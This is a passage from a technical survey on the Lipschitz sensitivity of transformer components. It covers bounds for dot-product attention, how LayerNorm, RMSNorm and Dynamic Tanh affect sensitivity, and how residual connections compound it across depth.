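Kim and colleagues tested a trained attention layer by repeatedly adjusting its inputs to increase the norm of its Jacobian, and the norm kept rising. This shows that the trained weights were not an exception to the theorem. But the search put no limit on the size of the tokens, so the result doesn't show how sensitive the layer is on real text.

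The theorem directly affects models that must be inverted, such as some generative models. A residual layer x + f(x) is guaranteed to be invertible if f has a Lipschitz constant below 1, and designers usually ensure this by dividing f by a known bound. For dot-product attention over unrestricted inputs, no divisor is large enough. Kim and colleagues multiplied randomly initialized attention by 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 and tried to recover its inputs, which were sequences of 64 tokens with one token set to zero. The standard iterative method failed in each case. An inverse may still exist, because a constant below 1 is sufficient for invertibility but not necessary.

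One also can't infer much about typical inputs from an infinite worst case. Castin and colleagues multiplied all the tokens of a sequence by a growing factor R and found that, if each token has a single highest-scoring token, the local Lipschitz constant eventually settles at or below ‖V‖₂√n. The sequences with exact ties for the highest score, such as 0, s and −s, form a set of zero volume.

Near ties between scores can still produce a large derivative when the tokens are moderate in size. Suppose the tokens are 0.01, 1 and −1, and a = 1. The derivative of the first output with respect to its own token is about 1. Multiplying all three tokens by 10 raises it to 42, because the scores are still close together while the tokens are now far apart. Multiplying the original tokens by 30 lowers it to about 0.1, because the highest-scoring token has nearly all the weight. Since dot-product attention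 has no global Lipschitz constant, Yudin and colleagues use local constants, which depend on the attention weights at the given input.

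## How sensitive attention is when token sizes are bounded

If no token is longer than R, dot-product attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. Castin and colleagues proved that one head acting on n tokens has a constant of at most

√3 · ‖V‖₂ · (‖A‖₂²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)^(1/2)

in the Frobenius norm. With ‖A‖₂ = ‖V‖₂ = R = 1, this is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000, so it grows like √n. The bound from the SpecFormer paper is much looser. As Yudin and colleagues restate it, it grows like n³ for tokens of fixed size. It exceeds 2 million at 100 tokens of length 1, even if the query, key and value matrices all have spectral norm 1.

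The formula depends on the query-key matrix A and the token radius R only through the product c = ‖A‖₂R². Every attention score lies between −c and c.

### Values, keys and queries

When the tokens change, the output of token i changes for three reasons. We assume the change to the whole sequence has Frobenius norm 1 and leave out V for now.

The values that token i averages have changed. A weighted average of the token changes has length at most 1, so the n outputs together move by at most √n.

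The keys have also moved, which changes the scores in row i and therefore the weights. Each score changes by at most ‖A‖₂R times the distance the other token moves, and the tokens have variance at most R² under any attention weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each output moves by at most c, and all n outputs together move by at most c√n.

Finally, token i's query changes. This affects only output i, so its total effect over all outputs is at most c, with no factor of √n.

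Adding the three parts and restoring V gives the bound ‖V‖₂((1 + c)√n + c). When c = 1, this is 21 for 100 tokens and 201 for 10,000. Castin and colleagues combine the parts through their squares, which loosens the bound by a factor of up to √3 and gives 25 and 245. All three bounds are valid, but the one in their theorem is the loosest because it has 4n + 1 where their proof yields n + 1.

The bound overstates attention's sensitivity when tokens are long but close together. Castin and colleagues also give a version for tokens at most r apart. It replaces c with ρr, where ρ is an upper bound on the length of any token after multiplication by A or its transpose. If ‖A‖₂ = 1 and the tokens have length 27 and are at most 1 apart, c is 729 but ρr is at most 27.

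### One outlier and a crowd

The growth like √n is real, because one token can control nearly all the outputs. Suppose A has a negative eigenvalue −γ with unit eigenvector u. Place one token at Ru and the other n − 1 at −Ru. A token in the crowd has a score of −γR² with each member of the crowd and γR² with the outlier, so its weight on the outlier is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)exp(−2γR²)).

With γR² = 5 and 100 tokens, the attention weight on the outlier is 0.996. If V is the identity, the outputs of all 99 tokens in the crowd nearly equal the outlier. Moving the outlier outward by a small δ moves each of these outputs by 1.04δ, slightly more than δ because the weight on the outlier also increases. Together, the outputs move by at least 10.3δ in the Frobenius norm.

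Castin and colleagues use such inputs to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over tokens of length at most R. When V is the identity, the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 for every n up to 1 + exp(2γR²). If A has a positive eigenvalue instead, they place the cluster of tokens at Ru/2, and γ is one eighth of that eigenvalue.

With γR² = 1, this guarantee stops at 8 tokens. With γR² = 5, it extends to about 22,000. Castin and colleagues report values of γR² between about 100 and 1,000 for BERT and GPT-2, so the limit is above 10⁸⁶ tokens.

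The upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on n but not on c. With c = 100 and n = 100, the theorem gives an upper bound of about 3,500, whereas the lower bound is 5. Some of this gap reflects real sensitivity that the outlier example misses, since the near-ties in the previous section produce a constant that grows like R² at fixed length. At other inputs of the same size, attention is hardly sensitive at all. If all the tokens are identical and V is the identity, the local constant is 1 for any n and R.

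### Very long sequences

The bound of order √n tends to infinity as the sequence length n grows, but the true Lipschitz constant does not. All scores lie between −c and c, so no attention weight in a row can be more than e^(2c) times another, and none can exceed e^(2c)/n. A single outlying token therefore can't keep a large share of the attention once n is large enough.

Castin and colleagues give a bound that applies at every length,

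‖V‖₂(1 + 3c)e^(2c),

and credit the underlying calculation to Geshkovski and colleagues (2023). The proof treats a sequence as a distribution of tokens in space and measures the distance between two distributions by how far their mass has to move.

With ‖V‖₂ = 1 and c = 1, the length-free bound is about 30, which is smaller than the √n theorem's bound for sequences of about 58 tokens or more. With c = 10, the length-free bound rises to about 1.5 × 10¹⁰, and the √n theorem's bound is smaller for sequences of up to about 2 × 10¹⁷ tokens. For the values of c in trained language models, only the √n theorem gives a useful bound.

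The limit on individual weights also gives a smaller bound that doesn't depend on sequence length. The weights on any one token sum to at most e^(2c) over all n rows. This replaces √n with e^c in the terms from the values and keys, so the Lipschitz constant is at most ‖V‖₂((1 + c)e^c + c). This bound is about 6.4‖V‖₂ for c = 1 and 240,000‖V‖₂ for c = 10.

The exponential growth is unavoidable. When γR² = c = 10 and the input consists of one outlier and a crowd of e²⁰ (about 485 million) tokens, each token in the crowd gives half its attention to the outlier and half to the crowd. The attention weights are therefore highly sensitive, and the outlier still influences every output. The local Lipschitz constant at this input is at least 121,000, which is half the upper bound.

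Castin and colleagues note that dividing attention's output by the length-free bound would make it 1-Lipschitz at all lengths but leave very little signal on short sequences. Where the length is fixed, as in many vision transformers, they consider dividing by the √n bound promising.

### Very large tokens

As the previous section noted, making the tokens larger at a fixed length eventually stops increasing the local constant for almost every sequence. This happens because, if each token has a single highest-scoring token, its softmax weights approach one-hot exponentially fast as R grows. The parts due to keys and queries contain a factor of R², but the exponential convergence outpaces it, so both parts vanish.

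The remaining map is linear, and each output is V times the single token it attends to. If m is the largest number of outputs that attend to the same token, the limiting Lipschitz constant is ‖V‖₂√m. For 100 tokens, the constant is 5‖V‖₂ when m = 25 and 10‖V‖₂ when all the outputs attend to the same token.

No single R is large enough for every sequence, because the closer the second-highest score is to the highest, the larger R must be before the attention weights become nearly one-hot. Castin and colleagues also call the one-hot description oversimplified, since rows in trained models usually have several weights that are not close to zero.

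### Causal masks

The argument with values, keys and queries works row by row, so the bound of order √n also holds for attention with a causal mask, which hides later tokens. Castin and colleagues state this masked bound with n + 1 in place of 4n + 1. The result for large tokens also holds, but in the example with one outlier, the outlier has to come first so that all later tokens can attend to it.

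Castin and colleagues also state that their length-independent bound holds unchanged for masked attention, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose there are two tokens, every score is zero and V = 1. The outputs are x₁ and (x₁ + x₂)/2. Moving x₁ by 1 changes the outputs by 1 and 1/2, so the change has a Frobenius norm of about 1.12, but with c = 0 the formula gives a bound of 1. The proof compares tokens at one position at a time, although a masked output depends on all earlier positions.

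A bound that doesn't depend on sequence length does exist, but its constants are larger. Under a mask, each weight in row i is at most e^(2c)/i, so the outputs behave like running averages up to a factor of e^(2c). Hardy's inequality says that the Euclidean norm of a sequence of running averages is at most twice that of the original sequence. The same calculation as before then gives a bound of ‖V‖₂(2(1 + 2c)e^(2c) + c), or about 45‖V‖₂ for c = 1.

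### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues measured how the constant grows on real text in individual attention layers of GPT-2 and BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions. Both models have 12 layers with 12 heads each and represent each token with 768 numbers. They also ran BERT with a causal mask, and GPT-2 with both trained and random weights.

The text came from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. For every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, 10 non-overlapping passages were run through the model, and the tokens entering the chosen attention layer were recorded for each.

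For 100 tokens, the layer's Jacobian is a 76,800 × 76,800 matrix, so they never computed it in full. They found its spectral norm by power iteration, which starts with a random change to the input and repeatedly multiplies it by the Jacobian and then by the Jacobian's transpose. The change gradually turns toward the direction that the layer stretches most, and the factor by which each round stretches it converges to the square of the spectral norm.

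On real text, the constant grew roughly like n^(1/4) in both versions of BERT and in the GPT-2 with random weights, so it doubles when a passage becomes 16 times as long. Going from 2 to 100 tokens multiplies it by about 2.7, compared with about 7 if it grew like √n.

Castin and colleagues then fed the same layers constructed inputs, each with one outlier token and a crowd of other tokens along an eigenvector of one head's query-key matrix, and the constant grew like √n. In the two BERT models, the outlier's length was 15.5 or 21.5, about the average token length on real text. The GPT-2 with random weights needed an outlier of length 100, but its tokens from real text had length 27.7. Smaller outliers gave slower growth, so in that model the experiment did not reach the worst-case rate at realistic token sizes.

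These inputs may not be the ones to which attention is most sensitive. Castin and colleagues first tried to find sensitive inputs by gradient ascent, which worked poorly. They also fed the constructed tokens directly into the attention layer without checking whether any text would produce them.

GPT-2 with its trained weights was the exception, since its Lipschitz constant sometimes grew faster than √n on real text. Castin and colleagues traced this to the learned position encodings, which made the average token norm depend on passage length. The theorem still holds, but it describes growth at a fixed R, and here R changed with n.

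### A bound that uses the attention weights

Castin and colleagues' bounds are the same for every input of a given length and radius. Yudin and colleagues instead bound the local constant at a particular input X:

‖V‖₂ · (‖P‖₂ + 2‖X‖₂²‖A‖₂ · max_i ‖J_i‖₂).

Here P is the matrix of attention weights and J_i is the softmax Jacobian of row i. The term ‖P‖₂ accounts for changes in the values. The other term accounts for changes in the weights, and it has a factor of 2 because the weights depend on both the queries and the keys.

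For 100 identical tokens with c = 5 and ‖V‖₂ = 1, every attention weight is 1/100, so ‖P‖₂ = 1 and every ‖J_i‖₂ = 1/100. Since ‖X‖₂² = 100R², the bound is 1 + 2c = 11. The true constant is 1, and Castin and colleagues' theorem gives 174. For the example with one outlier and γR² = c = 5, the bound is about 20, the true constant is at least 10.3, and the theorem again gives 174.

The new bound can also be much worse. ‖X‖₂² can be as large as nR², and ‖J_i‖₂ reaches 1/2 when a row divides its weight equally between two tokens. The bound then grows in proportion to n, as Yudin and colleagues acknowledge. But when they ran the vision transformer ViT-L on 5,000 images with 196 tokens each, the softmax factor more than compensated for this, and their bound was tighter than the earlier ones in every head and layer.

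Concentrated attention has opposite effects on the two terms. Many models have attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the weight. If every row puts nearly all its weight on the same sink, each ‖J_i‖₂ approaches zero, and Yudin and colleagues suggest that such concentration can stabilize a model. But ‖P‖₂ then approaches √n, compared with 1 under uniform attention, because a change to the sink reaches every output.

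Yudin and colleagues also derive a bound that depends only on n and c, ‖V‖₂√n(1 + 2c). For c = 1, it gives 30 at 100 tokens and 300 at 10,000, which improves on Castin and colleagues' theorem as stated. It is still larger than the sum of the contributions from values, keys and queries.

### The most affected token

Emadi measures changes in the max-token norm, which records only the largest change to any one token, and obtains a bound with no length factor. Suppose no token moves by more than 1. A weighted average of the tokens then also moves by at most 1, however many there are. Each score changes by at most 2‖A‖₂R, since both of its tokens may move. The absolute changes in a row's weights therefore sum to at most θ · 2‖A‖₂R, where θ is the softmax sensitivity from the section on softmax, which never exceeds 1. No token is longer than R, so for a single head the local constant is at most

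‖V‖₂(1 + 2θc),

with θ taken from the most sensitive row. Emadi keeps the query and key matrices separate, which can make the bound larger than this version with the merged matrix A.

Replacing θ by 1 gives a bound that holds for all tokens of length at most R. This bound is 3 when c = ‖V‖₂ = 1. The replacement loosens the bound only slightly, because θ was close to 1 in at least half of the rows that Emadi sampled during training, and a head needs only one such row for the loss to be small. A causal mask doesn't change the bound, since each row still averages its unmasked tokens.

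Attention's worst-case sensitivity also grows like R² in this norm. In the previous section's example with tokens 0, s and −s, the derivative is 2s²/3 + 1/3, about a third of the bound, 1 + 2s².

The bound can still be large even though it doesn't depend on n. For token vectors of length √768 and heads of width 64, Emadi's formula gives each head a bound of ‖V‖₂(1 + 192‖W_Q‖₂‖W_K‖₂).

The table compares the bounds for ‖V‖₂ = 1:

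| Bound | Norm | c = 1, n = 100 | c = 1, n = 10,000 | c = 10, n = 100 | c = 10, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castin and colleagues, order √n | Frobenius | 39 | 387 | 347 | 3,468 |
| Castin and colleagues, length-free | Frobenius | 30 | 30 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Yudin and colleagues, order √n | Frobenius | 30 | 300 | 210 | 2,100 |
| Sum of values, keys and queries | Frobenius | 21 | 201 | 120 | 1,110 |
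| Emadi, with merged A | Max-token | 3 | 3 | 21 | 21 |

Emadi's numbers are smaller because they measure how far the most affected output moves, rather than the Frobenius norm of the change across all outputs. If an outlier token moves by 0.01 and 10,000 other tokens copy it, the first measure is about 0.01 and the second is about 1.

Multiplying any max-token bound by √n gives a Frobenius bound. The bound 1 + 2c becomes √n(1 + 2c), the same formula that Yudin and colleagues derived directly in the Frobenius norm. The factor √n comes from adding up changes over tokens.

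Converting a Frobenius bound to a max-token bound also multiplies it by √n. For 100 tokens, the Frobenius bound of 39 becomes a max-token bound of 390, while Emadi's direct argument gives 3. It is therefore better to derive the bound directly in the norm that matches the perturbation.

### Several heads

These formulas all describe a single head. For a whole layer, Castin and colleagues use a rule from Kim and colleagues, which multiplies each head's constant by the norm of its share of the output matrix and adds the results. The rule assumes that all the heads' changes can line up in the layer's output.

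Before the output matrix mixes them, however, the heads' outputs occupy separate coordinates. Yudin and colleagues use this to bound the heads' joint Lipschitz constant by the square root of the sum of their squared constants. If 12 heads each have constant L and the output matrix is orthogonal, the layer's bound falls from 12L to about 3.5L. The same step works in the max-token norm, where Emadi uses the plain sum.

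The smaller bound still assumes that a single input change is the worst case for every head at once. Castin and colleagues left a finer analysis of the interactions between the heads' matrices for future work.

*How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) also combines the heads' value matrices by the root of the sum of squares, and its multi-head bound in the Frobenius norm does not depend on sequence length. The bound applies to Sinkhorn attention, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of the attention matrix P until each row and column sums to 1. Then ‖P‖₂ is 1, because the total attention each token receives is at most 1. The other tokens therefore cannot all copy a single outlier, as they can in ordinary softmax attention.

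## What layer normalization does to sensitivity

Normalization keeps the token radius R finite, but changes to the input must also pass through the normalization, which has its own Lipschitz constant. LayerNorm divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries, so it magnifies small changes to a token whose entries are nearly equal.

### A fixed size for every token

If ε is zero, centring a token and dividing it by its standard deviation always gives a vector of length √d whose entries sum to zero. Multiplying by γ turns the sphere of radius √d into an ellipsoid, and adding β moves its centre from the origin to β. Castin and colleagues note that every LayerNorm output lies on this ellipsoid, and that RMSNorm outputs lie on one centred at the origin. With a positive ε, the outputs lie slightly inside it. Emadi bounds their length by

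R ≤ √d · (max|γ| + max|β|),

where max|γ| is the largest absolute entry of γ. A token can grow a thousandfold on its way through the network without exceeding this limit.

With RMSNorm, the attention matrices can absorb γ. The normalized token is √d · (x/‖x‖) · diag(γ), so the head gives the same output if it receives x/‖x‖ instead and uses the matrices

A′ = d · diag(γ) A diag(γ) and V′ = √d · diag(γ) V.

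All tokens now have length 1, so R = 1. If the entries of γ are all equal, the bounds stay the same, because ‖A′‖₂ is larger than ‖A‖₂ by the same factor that R² has decreased. If they differ, the bounds can improve. Suppose d = 2, γ = (1, 0.1) and A is diagonal with entries 1 and 10. The product c = ‖A‖₂R² is 20 before the change and 2 after it, because γ scales down the coordinate in which A is large. LayerNorm's γ can move into the matrices in the same way, but its β becomes a bias on the queries, keys and values.

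This bounds attention but not normalization, although Castin and colleagues present it as a simple way to bound the two together. The step from x to x/‖x‖ has a derivative of size 1/‖x‖, which grows without bound near the origin. In one dimension, for example, the tokens 0.001 and −0.001 become 1 and −1.

### The Jacobian

Let u be the token after centring, and let

s = √(‖u‖²/d + ε).

LayerNorm divides the centered token u by s, which we call the token's spread. Apart from ε, s is the standard deviation of the token's entries. The output is γ ⊙ u/s + β.

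A small change δ to the token changes u by Pδ, where P is the matrix that subtracts the mean. It also changes s, by u·δ/(ds). The quotient rule then gives

J = (1/s) · diag(γ) · (P − uuᵀ/(ds²)).

The matrix in brackets removes any change that adds the same number to every entry. It multiplies a change along u, which scales the token's deviations from its mean, by ε/s². Changes perpendicular to both of these directions pass through at full size. The bracket therefore never enlarges a change, and

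‖J‖₂ ≤ max|γ| / s.

When ε = 0, the bracket is exactly a projection, and LayerNorm's Jacobian is that projection divided by the standard deviation and scaled by γ. RMSNorm's Jacobian has the same form, with x replacing u, the identity replacing P, and the root mean square replacing the standard deviation.

LayerNorm divides by √(σ² + ε), which is never below √ε, so its Lipschitz constant over all inputs is at most max|γ|/√ε. For γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this bound is about 316, and LayerNorm reaches it exactly at a token whose entries are all equal. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁶ raises the bound to 1,000.

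If ε = 0, there is no bound, and the output is undefined when all entries are equal. This is why two papers appear to contradict each other. *LipsFormer* leaves ε out of the definition and concludes that LayerNorm is not Lipschitz. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (Than, 2025) proves a finite bound and identifies ε as the term that guarantees it.

### Tokens of two and three numbers

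Consider the token (t, −t), with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁵. Its mean is zero, so the first output is

t / √(t² + ε).

Increasing t from 0 to 0.001 raises this output from 0 to 0.30. The slope is 316 at t = 0, 8.7 at t = 0.01 and about 0.00001 at t = 1. With ε = 0, the output would jump at t = 0, from −1 for every negative t to 1 for every positive t.

The slope falls so quickly because a token with two entries can change in only two ways. Adding a constant has no effect, and scaling the deviations has almost none once t is much larger than √ε. A token with three or more entries can also change the pattern of its deviations, and LayerNorm multiplies that kind of change by 1/s. For the token (1, −1, 0), the slope is about 0.00002 along the token itself but 1.22 along (1, 1, −2).

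Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, uses three tokens to show that spread matters here and length does not:

| Token | LayerNorm output | Spread | Largest slope, LayerNorm | Largest slope, RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.46 |
| (10, 20, 30) | (−1.22, 0, 1.22) | 8.2 | 0.12 | 0.046 |
| (100, 100, 100) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.003 | 316 | 0.01 |

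Adding 0.01 to the last entry of each token changes the LayerNorm output by 0.005 for the first token, 0.0005 for the second and 1.44 for the third. The third token has the largest norm, but its entries are all equal. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean, so it is highly sensitive only when all of a token's entries are close to zero.

A slope of 316 can't persist over a long distance, because the outputs stay on or inside the ellipsoid. With 768 entries and γ = 1, any two outputs are at most 2√768 ≈ 55 apart. LayerNorm can therefore magnify an input change 316 times only if that change is shorter than about 0.18.

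### Measured spreads

Buehlmaier measured this relation in a looped transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. Each iteration adds the block's output to a fraction of the previous state and feeds in the original input again. The network had random weights and processed 16 tokens of 32 numbers each.

Buehlmaier started from a state that no longer changed between iterations, shrank the input to the block by factors of up to about 300, and computed the block's full Jacobian each time, leaving out the residual connection. The local Lipschitz constant ranged from 0.24 to 981, but its product with s, the smallest spread of any token, was always between 2.2 and 4.2. The block's sensitivity was therefore about 3/s over three and a half orders of magnitude.

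LayerNorm treats each token separately, so the smallest spread of feature values within any token matters. One token with nearly equal feature values can make the whole block sensitive, even if the full sequence has an ordinary norm.

The constant reached its highest values only with artificial inputs. When Buehlmaier shrank only the state and left the re-injected input at its usual size, the smallest spread did not fall below about 0.8, and the constant levelled off near 4. A state designed to exactly cancel the re-injected input gave a constant of about 38,000.

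From the shrunken states, small disturbances grew by a factor of up to 147 over the next eight iterations, but the network always returned to its original settled state. *LipsFormer* attributes instability early in training to near-zero variance at LayerNorm's input. Buehlmaier warns that gradients could explode in such states but reports no evidence that training produces these states.

Measurements from larger models suggest large spreads. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted LayerNorm's inputs and outputs in trained transformers for images, speech and image generation. In the image model, ViT-B, about 99% of the inputs lay in a central range where the plot was nearly linear, but some were above 50 or below −50. These extreme values came from a few of the tokens' coordinates. Zhu and colleagues also found that in models trained with a substitute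 for LayerNorm, activations tended to have larger standard deviations in deeper layers.

A very large activation makes LayerNorm less sensitive to small changes in the token's other entries. Suppose one of 768 entries is 50 and the others have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The token's standard deviation is about 2.1, so LayerNorm roughly halves a typical small change to the other entries. If the large entry is 1,000, the standard deviation is about 36 and LayerNorm shrinks such a change to about 3% of its size. The large entry is 20 times as large in the second case, but its output only rises from 24 to 28.

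The standard deviations in Zhu and colleagues' comparison cover all the activations entering a layer. They can't show whether a few tokens have very little spread, which determines the largest local constant.

### Bounds for a whole layer

A worst-case bound has to allow for the least favourable token. For a pre-LN layer, Emadi proves the bound

(1 + L_N · L_A)(1 + L_N · L_F)

in the max-token norm. L_A and L_F are bounds for attention and the feed-forward layer, the ones come from the residual connections, and L_N is max|γ|/√ε.

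Suppose L_A = 3, as for the head with c = 1 in the previous section, and L_F = 1. With γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the bound for the layer is about 300,000. If every token had a spread of at least 1 at both normalizations, L_N would be 1 and the bound would be 8. With spreads of at least 10, the bound would be 1.4. Emadi's post-LN bound contains L_N squared, so ε dominates that bound too.

A token could come near 300,000 only if its entries were almost equal both when it enters attention and when it enters the feed-forward layer. Ordinary tokens are far from constant. The distance from a token to the nearest constant vector is √d times the standard deviation of its entries, or 27.7 for 768 entries with a standard deviation of 1.

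This distance also gives a local bound. Moving a token by at most r lowers its standard deviation σ by at most r/√d, so within that distance LayerNorm's constant is at most

max|γ| / (σ − r/√d),

as long as the denominator is positive. With 768 entries, γ = 1, σ = 1 and r = 1, this is 1.04, compared with 316 for the global bound. To use the local bound inside a network, one has to know how far the earlier layers can move the token.

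Sensitivity can still build up over many layers when no token is nearly constant. Suppose each layer halves the second entry of a two-number token and then applies RMSNorm, with no residual connection. The token (0, √2) becomes (0, 0.71), and RMSNorm doubles it back to (0, √2). If the first entry is a tiny δ instead of 0, the weights leave it unchanged and RMSNorm doubles it, so after 20 layers it has grown by a factor of about a million. This happens even though the weights never enlarge either entry and the root mean square never falls below 0.5.

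*On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that batch normalization, which rescales each feature across a batch of inputs, can cause this kind of exponential growth even when every weight matrix is orthogonal and so preserves all lengths. With RMSNorm, orthogonal weights can't cause the growth because they don't change a token's length, but the weights in the example above can.

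Soleymani and colleagues' proof uses two exponentially close inputs. One has linearly dependent columns at every layer, while the other gradually moves away from linear dependence. In their experiments with two-dimensional layers, pairs built this way separated exponentially with depth. For random pairs of nearby inputs, the median and 95th-percentile ratios stayed nearly flat.

Than reaches an almost opposite conclusion for feed-forward networks, namely that adding normalization layers can reduce the Lipschitz constant exponentially in the number of such layers. The result assumes that the inputs to these layers have large variance, so each layer divides by a large number.

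The exponential reduction is measured against the same network without normalization. If we multiply the weights just before a LayerNorm by 10, the unnormalized network becomes ten times as sensitive. With LayerNorm and ε = 0, the network's function does not change, because dividing by the larger spread cancels the larger weights. Part of the reduction therefore comes from cancelling growth that the weights caused. The two papers are compatible, since Than assumes large variances and Soleymani and colleagues choose the least favourable weights and inputs.

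### Centring without dividing

*LipsFormer* avoids the division with an operation called CenterNorm:

CenterNorm(x) = γ ⊙ d/(d − 1) · (x − mean(x)) + β.

*LipsFormer* replaces layer normalization with CenterNorm, whose Lipschitz constant for γ = 1 is d/(d − 1), where d is the number of entries. This is 1.0013 for 768 entries, and *LipsFormer* rounds it to 1. Centring alone would have a constant of exactly 1, but *LipsFormer* adds the factor d/(d − 1) as a heuristic to offset the contraction that centring causes. Training can increase γ, so the bound continues to hold only if something limits γ.

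CenterNorm does not limit the size of its outputs. It maps (1, 2, 3) to (−1.5, 0, 1.5) and (10, 20, 30) to (−15, 0, 15). Dot-product attention placed after it would still have no global Lipschitz constant, but *LipsFormer* uses cosine similarity instead.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that ordinary attention needs some limit on token size. They replaced LayerNorm in two image transformers with learned scaling alone, which multiplies every entry without bounding it. The larger model, ViT-B, reached 61.0% accuracy on the ImageNet classification task before training diverged. With a bounded function applied after the scaling, it trained to completion and reached 82.5%.

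### Dynamic Tanh and its successors

That bounded function is the basis of Dynamic Tanh, or DyT, which Zhu and colleagues propose as a replacement for normalization:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β.

Here α is a single learned number for the whole layer, and tanh acts on each entry separately. The formula contains no mean or standard deviation. The function is steepest at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly |α| · max|γ|. With the usual starting values, α = 0.5 and γ = 1, the constant is 0.5.

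Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, DyT's outputs also satisfy the same bound as LayerNorm's, R ≤ √d · (max|γ| + max|β|). DyT therefore gives attention a bounded input without the 1/√ε factor. In the example above with L_A = 3 and L_F = 1, the layer's Lipschitz bound falls from about 300,000 to 3.75. At the token (100, 100, 100), LayerNorm has a slope of 316, but DyT's slope is practically zero because tanh is flat there.

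Replacing normalization with DyT has little effect on performance. ViT-B reached 82.5% on ImageNet with DyT and 82.3% with LayerNorm. For LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the training loss with DyT either matched the loss with RMSNorm or was 0.01 higher. The language models did need a carefully chosen starting α. The best values for the 7-billion-parameter model were 0.8 before attention and 0.2 elsewhere, while the best for the largest model were 0.2 before attention and 0.05 elsewhere.

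Two later works use other bounded functions. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched over functions that act on each entry separately and selected the error function erf. Its layer, Derf, computes γ ⊙ erf(αx + b) + β, where b is a learned shift. The slope of erf is at most 2/√π ≈ 1.13, so for any b, Derf has Lipschitz constant 1.13 · |α| · max|γ|, or 0.56 at its starting values.

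*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm and proposes an inverse square root unit that handles outliers more like normalization does. Apart from scaling, the unit computes x/√(x² + a) for some a > 0. LayerNorm produces the same curve for the token (t, −t), with ε in place of a. The slope is at most 1/√a, so the bound is useful only if a stays well above zero.

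None of these constants is guaranteed after training, because α and γ can grow. Zhu and colleagues found that α closely follows 1 divided by the standard deviation of the layer's activations, during and after training. A trained DyT layer therefore has about the same slope near zero as LayerNorm has for a token of typical spread. Unlike DyT, LayerNorm becomes steeper for tokens with little spread. For tokens with a large spread, LayerNorm becomes flatter for all entries, while DyT becomes flatter only for the large ones. For example, with α = 0.5 and a token of spread 10, DyT has a slope of 0.5 for entries near zero, while LayerNorm's largest slope is 0.1.

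DyT's much smaller worst-case bound therefore does not show that a trained model is less sensitive on ordinary inputs. Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy, training loss and speed, none of which measures robustness to adversarial inputs. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) analyses how signals pass through networks with DyT or Derf, but its theory covers only the start of training, when γ is 1 and β is 0.

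## How residual connections carry sensitivity through depth

Each transformer block has two residual connections, so a 12-layer model makes 24 residual additions. A change to the input can reach the output through the blocks or around them.

If f has Lipschitz constant L, the triangle inequality gives

‖(x + f(x)) − (y + f(y))‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − y‖,

so x + f(x) has a constant of at most 1 + L. These bounds multiply, giving (1 + L)^N after N additions. With L = 1, the bound is 4,096 after 12 additions and about 17 million after 24.

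The bound is exact when every change in the input makes f's output change in the same direction. Newhouse and colleagues give the example f(x) = x, which has Lipschitz constant 1 and doubles the signal at every layer. The function f(x) = −x also has constant 1, but it makes x + f(x) zero for every input. If f rotates every vector by 90 degrees, each layer multiplies distances by √2, and 24 layers multiply them by 4,096.

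Growth can be much slower still. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = (0, x₁), so that each residual layer maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁ + x₂). Each layer's exact Lipschitz constant is 1.62, and the product over 24 layers is about 104,000. But the 24 layers together map (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 24x₁ + x₂), which has a constant of only about 24. The growth is linear because f depends only on x₁, which no layer changes.

### Averaging instead of adding

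*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm* replaces the sum with a weighted average,

((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · f(x),

where N is the number of residual layers. Each layer then has a constant of at most (N − 1)/N + L/N = 1 + (L − 1)/N. All N layers together have at most

(1 + (L − 1)/N)^N,

which tends to e^(L−1) as N grows and equals 1 at every depth when L = 1.

| Constant L of each f | Plain sum, 24 layers | Weighted average, 24 layers | Weighted average, limit |
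|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17,000 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 17 million | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.66 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 2,090 | 8,100 |

The paper's proposition about this layer concerns sharpness, a bound on second derivatives, which it proves does not grow with depth when L = 1. The total constant of 1 follows from the paper's rules for combining modules, which multiply sensitivities when modules are composed and add them when outputs are summed. (A line of code in its appendix inverts the first weight to N/(N − 1). With 24 layers and L = 1, that version would have a bound of about 7.)

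Making L equal 1 is hard. The paper's attention divides scores by the head width instead of its square root, and multiplies the output by 1/3 because the queries, keys and values all come from the same input. Even so, its Lipschitz constant is 1 only if the root mean square of each query, key and value vector is at most 1. Averaging helps maintain this condition, because the average of two vectors within the limit is also within it. But the weight matrices must also not enlarge the vectors, and the paper constrains these matrices only at the start of training.

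Newhouse and colleagues used the same weighted average and enforced limits on the weights throughout training. They could not reach high accuracy without letting the weight norms exceed 1. Activations can then exceed 1 too, and the bound grows with depth again.

The weighted average also weakens the direct path. After 24 layers, the part of the input that has bypassed every block has a weight of (23/24)²⁴, or 0.36, whereas a plain residual connection keeps it at 1.

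### Normalization inside or outside the sum

In a pre-LN layer, X + Attention(Norm(X)), normalization acts only on the branch. The Jacobian is I + J, where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of attention multiplied by that of normalization. Two such layers give

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁.

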